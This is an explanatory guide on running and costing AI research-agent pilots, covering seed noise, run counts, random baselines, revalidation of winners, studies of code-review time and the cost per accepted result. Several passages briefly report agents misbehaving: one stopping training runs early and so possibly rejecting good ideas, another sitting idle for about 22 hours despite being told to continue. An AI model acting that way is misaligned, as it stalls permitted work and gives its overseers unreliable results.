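To measure seed noise, the engineer runs the unchanged version about eight times with different seeds and calculates the standard deviation of the results. The seeds should also change the model's initial weights. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), an engineer trained seven extra models because some of his improvements were as small as 0.3%. The initial weights affected his results a lot, while other randomness in training had little effect.

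She then chooses the smallest difference worth detecting. The number of runs needed for each version is about

2 × (2.8 × noise ÷ difference)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

| Task | Noise | Difference to detect | Runs per version | Time to compare two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
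| Kernel | 0.5% | 2% | 1 | 4 minutes |
| Kernel | 0.5% | 0.5% | 16 | 64 minutes |
| Schedule | 0.0013 | 0.002 | 7 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Schedule | 0.0013 | 0.001 | 27 | 18 hours |
| Data mixture | Half the difference | Twice the noise | 4 | 8 weeks |

The kernel's 720 daily trials are enough for 360 decisions a day about gains of 2%, but only 22 about gains of 0.5%. The 72 schedule runs are enough for five decisions a day about differences of 0.002, or one about a difference of 0.001. With one cluster, the company could compare six pairs of data mixtures a year.

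The engineer can save runs by measuring the starting schedule thoroughly once. If she runs it 27 times and reuses those results, each new version needs only 4 runs instead of 7 to detect a difference of 0.002. But any error in the starting schedule's measured result then affects every comparison.

The noise estimate is uncertain. After eight runs, the true noise could be twice the measured value, which would quadruple the number of runs the comparison needs. Noise can also change with the code. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, it rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023 when the students varied the sequence length. At that noise level, the table's figure of 7 runs would rise to 21.

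*SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, offers a simpler rule of using at least three seeds and treating results with a signal-to-noise ratio below 2 as preliminary. This is close to the formula's result that three runs per version can detect a difference of about 2.3 times the noise. If the preferred version keeps changing as runs are added, the engineer has been basing decisions on too few runs.

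### Known methods and the room left

An engineer can usually tell whether familiar methods fit a task after an hour or two with papers, public code and contest records. Of the predictors considered, this fit best matched the results across task types. The engineer then has to decide how much of this material to give the agent. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents could read the contest's public submissions, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline. When the agents were told to come up with new ideas, neither made any progress.

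One of the agents found an important method only because staff had restarted it, which led it to download the latest submissions. On a multi-day task, the engineer should therefore have the agent check regularly for new work. If the agent spends its first day rediscovering methods that she found in an hour of searching, she gave it too little material.

She also needs to know how much improvement is possible and what it would be worth. Suppose the kernel takes 0.9 ms, and moving its data takes at least 0.6 ms. If the kernel accounts for 10% of the service's running time, cutting it to 0.6 ms would reduce the total by 3.3%. On a GPU bill of $20,000 a month, that would save at most $667 a month. If a kernel appears to run in less than 0.6 ms, someone should find out why before accepting the result.

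How much a training schedule can be shortened depends on how far the loss is below its limit. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, the starting recipe took 1,440 steps and reached an average loss of 3.2794, only 0.0006 under the limit. Cutting 30 steps raised the loss by 0.0038, or about 0.000125 per step, so only about five steps could have been cut without exceeding the limit. The students could cut all 30 steps only after lowering the loss with a small addition to the model's attention layers.

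Estimating how much a better data mixture could help is harder. If the company has already trained models on two very different mixtures and assessors can't tell the models' answers apart, fine adjustments to the mixture are unlikely to be worth weeks of training.

### A one-day pilot

The schedule pilot fits into one day, which allows 72 runs. The starting schedule gets 8 runs, and 36 ideas get one run each. The best seven ideas then get three more runs each, and the best of those gets seven new runs. An idea that lowers the loss by 0.002 has about a 75% chance of making the top seven if the other ideas have no effect. The students in *modded nanoGPT WR* screened more cautiously. They dropped about a third of their ideas after one run and typically gave the rest eight more. At that rate, 36 ideas would take about 228 runs, or more than three days.

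The engineer also has to decide when the pilot will stop. Before each experiment, Jain and Linares had the agent write down which result would count against its idea. Their software ended the search when six successful runs in a row did not beat the earlier best by more than the noise. They also compared the agent with random search over the same settings, and the random search found no acceptable network for the docking task.

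Comparing an agent with a random baseline can show that the agent adds nothing. *research loops* describes a test in which each agent repeated a small tuning task ten times, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than random choices.

Other problems show up in the log. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, Codex sometimes stopped training runs before the learning rate had finished falling, so it may have rejected good ideas. Claude Code was idle for a total of about 22 hours in its first session, waiting for instructions even though it had been told to continue. A better harness might fix this, so idle hours don't prove the task is unsuitable for agents.

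### Revalidating the winner

Someone other than the agent should rerun the winning version with new seeds, and the engineer has to decide in advance what counts as a pass. Jain and Linares accept a result only if the average of its reruns beats the starting version by at least twice the noise and every rerun meets the safety condition.

They then undo the agent's changes one at a time to see which ones matter. On a simpler task, steering the spacecraft to a meeting point, five changes were essential. Each of the other four seemed unnecessary on its own, but removing all four together made the result worse, so they kept all nine. Removing parts can also improve the result. Prime Intellect cut about 20 more steps from its best recipe by deleting components and retuning some settings.

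The statistical test also has to match the claim. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, the new recipe's average loss was 0.00076 lower than the old one's, and the students report this difference with a p-value of 0.0014. But based on their averages and standard deviations, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The p-value fits a different test, of whether the new recipe's loss is below the limit of 3.28. Passing that test is enough for a speed record, but it doesn't show that the new recipe produces a better model.

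The kernel needs a final test inside the complete service, on input sizes the agent hasn't seen. A training run on a bigger model would show whether the schedule's saving carries over. Rerunning a failed result until it passes would turn the revalidation into another search.

### Review time in the field

The best recent evidence on review comes from ordinary software engineering. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The company reached that goal after ten months, but the number of changes per reviewer also doubled.

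People reviewed 89% of changes before the push and 68% at the end. The share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review became common. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance than the same developers' other changes of similar size. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though this measure could miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

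Other studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect:

- *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells developer analytics. The median time in review was 5.4 times as long in periods of high AI use as in periods of low use.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.
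- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes went through faster than people's in every month of its data. The share that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12%, close to the 14% for people's changes.

Faster acceptance could mean that agents submitted simpler changes or that reviewers looked less closely. The times in these studies also include waiting, so a change that spends two days in review may take only an hour of work. An engineer running a pilot should therefore record how many minutes reviewers spend on each change. If approvals become faster while comments disappear, reviewers have probably stopped checking carefully.

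### Cost per accepted result

The cost of each usable result from an agent is

(run cost + review cost) ÷ share of results accepted

Suppose a run, meaning one complete attempt by the agent, costs $500, including model fees and GPU time. Reviewing the result takes two hours at $150 an hour, which brings the total to $800. If the reviewer accepts half the results, each accepted one costs $1,600. At 25% acceptance, it costs $3,200. METR estimates that an expert needs 16 hours to achieve a 1% speedup on the NanoGPT speedrun, which would cost $2,400 at the same hourly rate. For a task of that length, the agent is cheaper if the reviewer accepts more than one result in three.

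This break-even point depends heavily on review time. If each review takes four hours, the agent needs an acceptance rate of 46% to break even. Automatic checks help because reviewers don't have to read the results that fail. If a quarter of the results are acceptable and automatic checks remove two thirds of the bad ones, the cost per accepted result falls from $3,200 to $2,600, which is still more than the expert charges.

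A pilot gives only a rough idea of the acceptance rate. If the reviewer accepts two of four results, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 93%. If the true rate were one in three, eight rejections in a row would happen only 4% of the time, so eight rejections are a good reason to stop. But eight attempts cost $6,400, so a pilot that long makes sense only for a company with many similar tasks.

For a single task, the engineer can give the agent one attempt and hire the expert if it fails. The attempt costs $800, and the expert costs another $2,400 if needed, so trying the agent first saves money on average if its acceptance rate is above the same break-even rate of one in three. If she starts by treating every acceptance rate as equally likely, one failure lowers her estimate to one in three and a second lowers it to one in four. That is below break-even, so she should hand the task to the expert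 after two failures.

### Dividing a task between agent and expert

Splitting a task makes sense when a large part of it has a score that an agent can check quickly, but setting the goal or accepting the result takes judgment. The agent should get the scored part, and the expert should set the goal and make the final check. In Jain and Linares's work, for example, people wrote the simulator, the score and the list of settings, and the agent could change only the values of those settings.

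An expert may also need to step in during the search, as people did when kernel agents stopped making progress. Prime Intellect's staff intervened roughly 100 times, or about once per 100 training runs. At Zed, which makes a code editor, developers can review an agent's changes in the conversation where it writes them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that 33 people had made 570 changes to one of Zed's projects this way by mid-September 2026, but gives no figures for review time or quality.

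If the expert spends two hours defining the goal, the example above costs another $300, and the agent needs an acceptance rate of 38% rather than 33%. Small jobs aren't worth splitting, because an adjustment that takes an expert three hours costs $450, less than one agent attempt plus its review. Splitting also works badly if the expert changes the goal after every result, because the agent's earlier trials then measure the wrong thing.

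The kernel task hardly needs splitting. The engineer writes the checks, the agent works alone, and a colleague reviews the result. If an attempt and its review cost $500 and the reviewer accepts half the results, each accepted kernel costs $1,000. A kernel that achieves half the possible improvement saves $333 a month, so it pays for itself in three months.

The agent can search for a better schedule on the small model, and the expert can decide whether to test the best one on a bigger model. She should look for changes that depend on the small model's exact loss limit, since these are the least likely to work on the bigger model.

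Choosing the data mixture is the task that benefits most from being split between the expert and the agent. The expert decides what a good answer is and writes the assessors' instructions. The agent prepares candidate mixtures and trains small models on them, about 56 in a week. The expert then picks one mixture to compare with the current one, using a week-long run for each.

The assessors need to compare 784 pairs of answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one model's answers 55% of the time, which takes about 39 hours at three minutes a pair. But comparing more pairs reduces only the noise in the assessors' comparisons. With one training run per mixture, the difference could still come from the random seed, so the expert has to make the final choice on incomplete evidence.

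The company pays for the assessors and the week-long runs whether an agent or an expert does the search, so these costs don't affect the choice. If the search would take an expert 40 hours and cost $6,000, an agent that costs $800 per attempt, including review, is cheaper even if only one attempt in seven produces a usable set of candidates.
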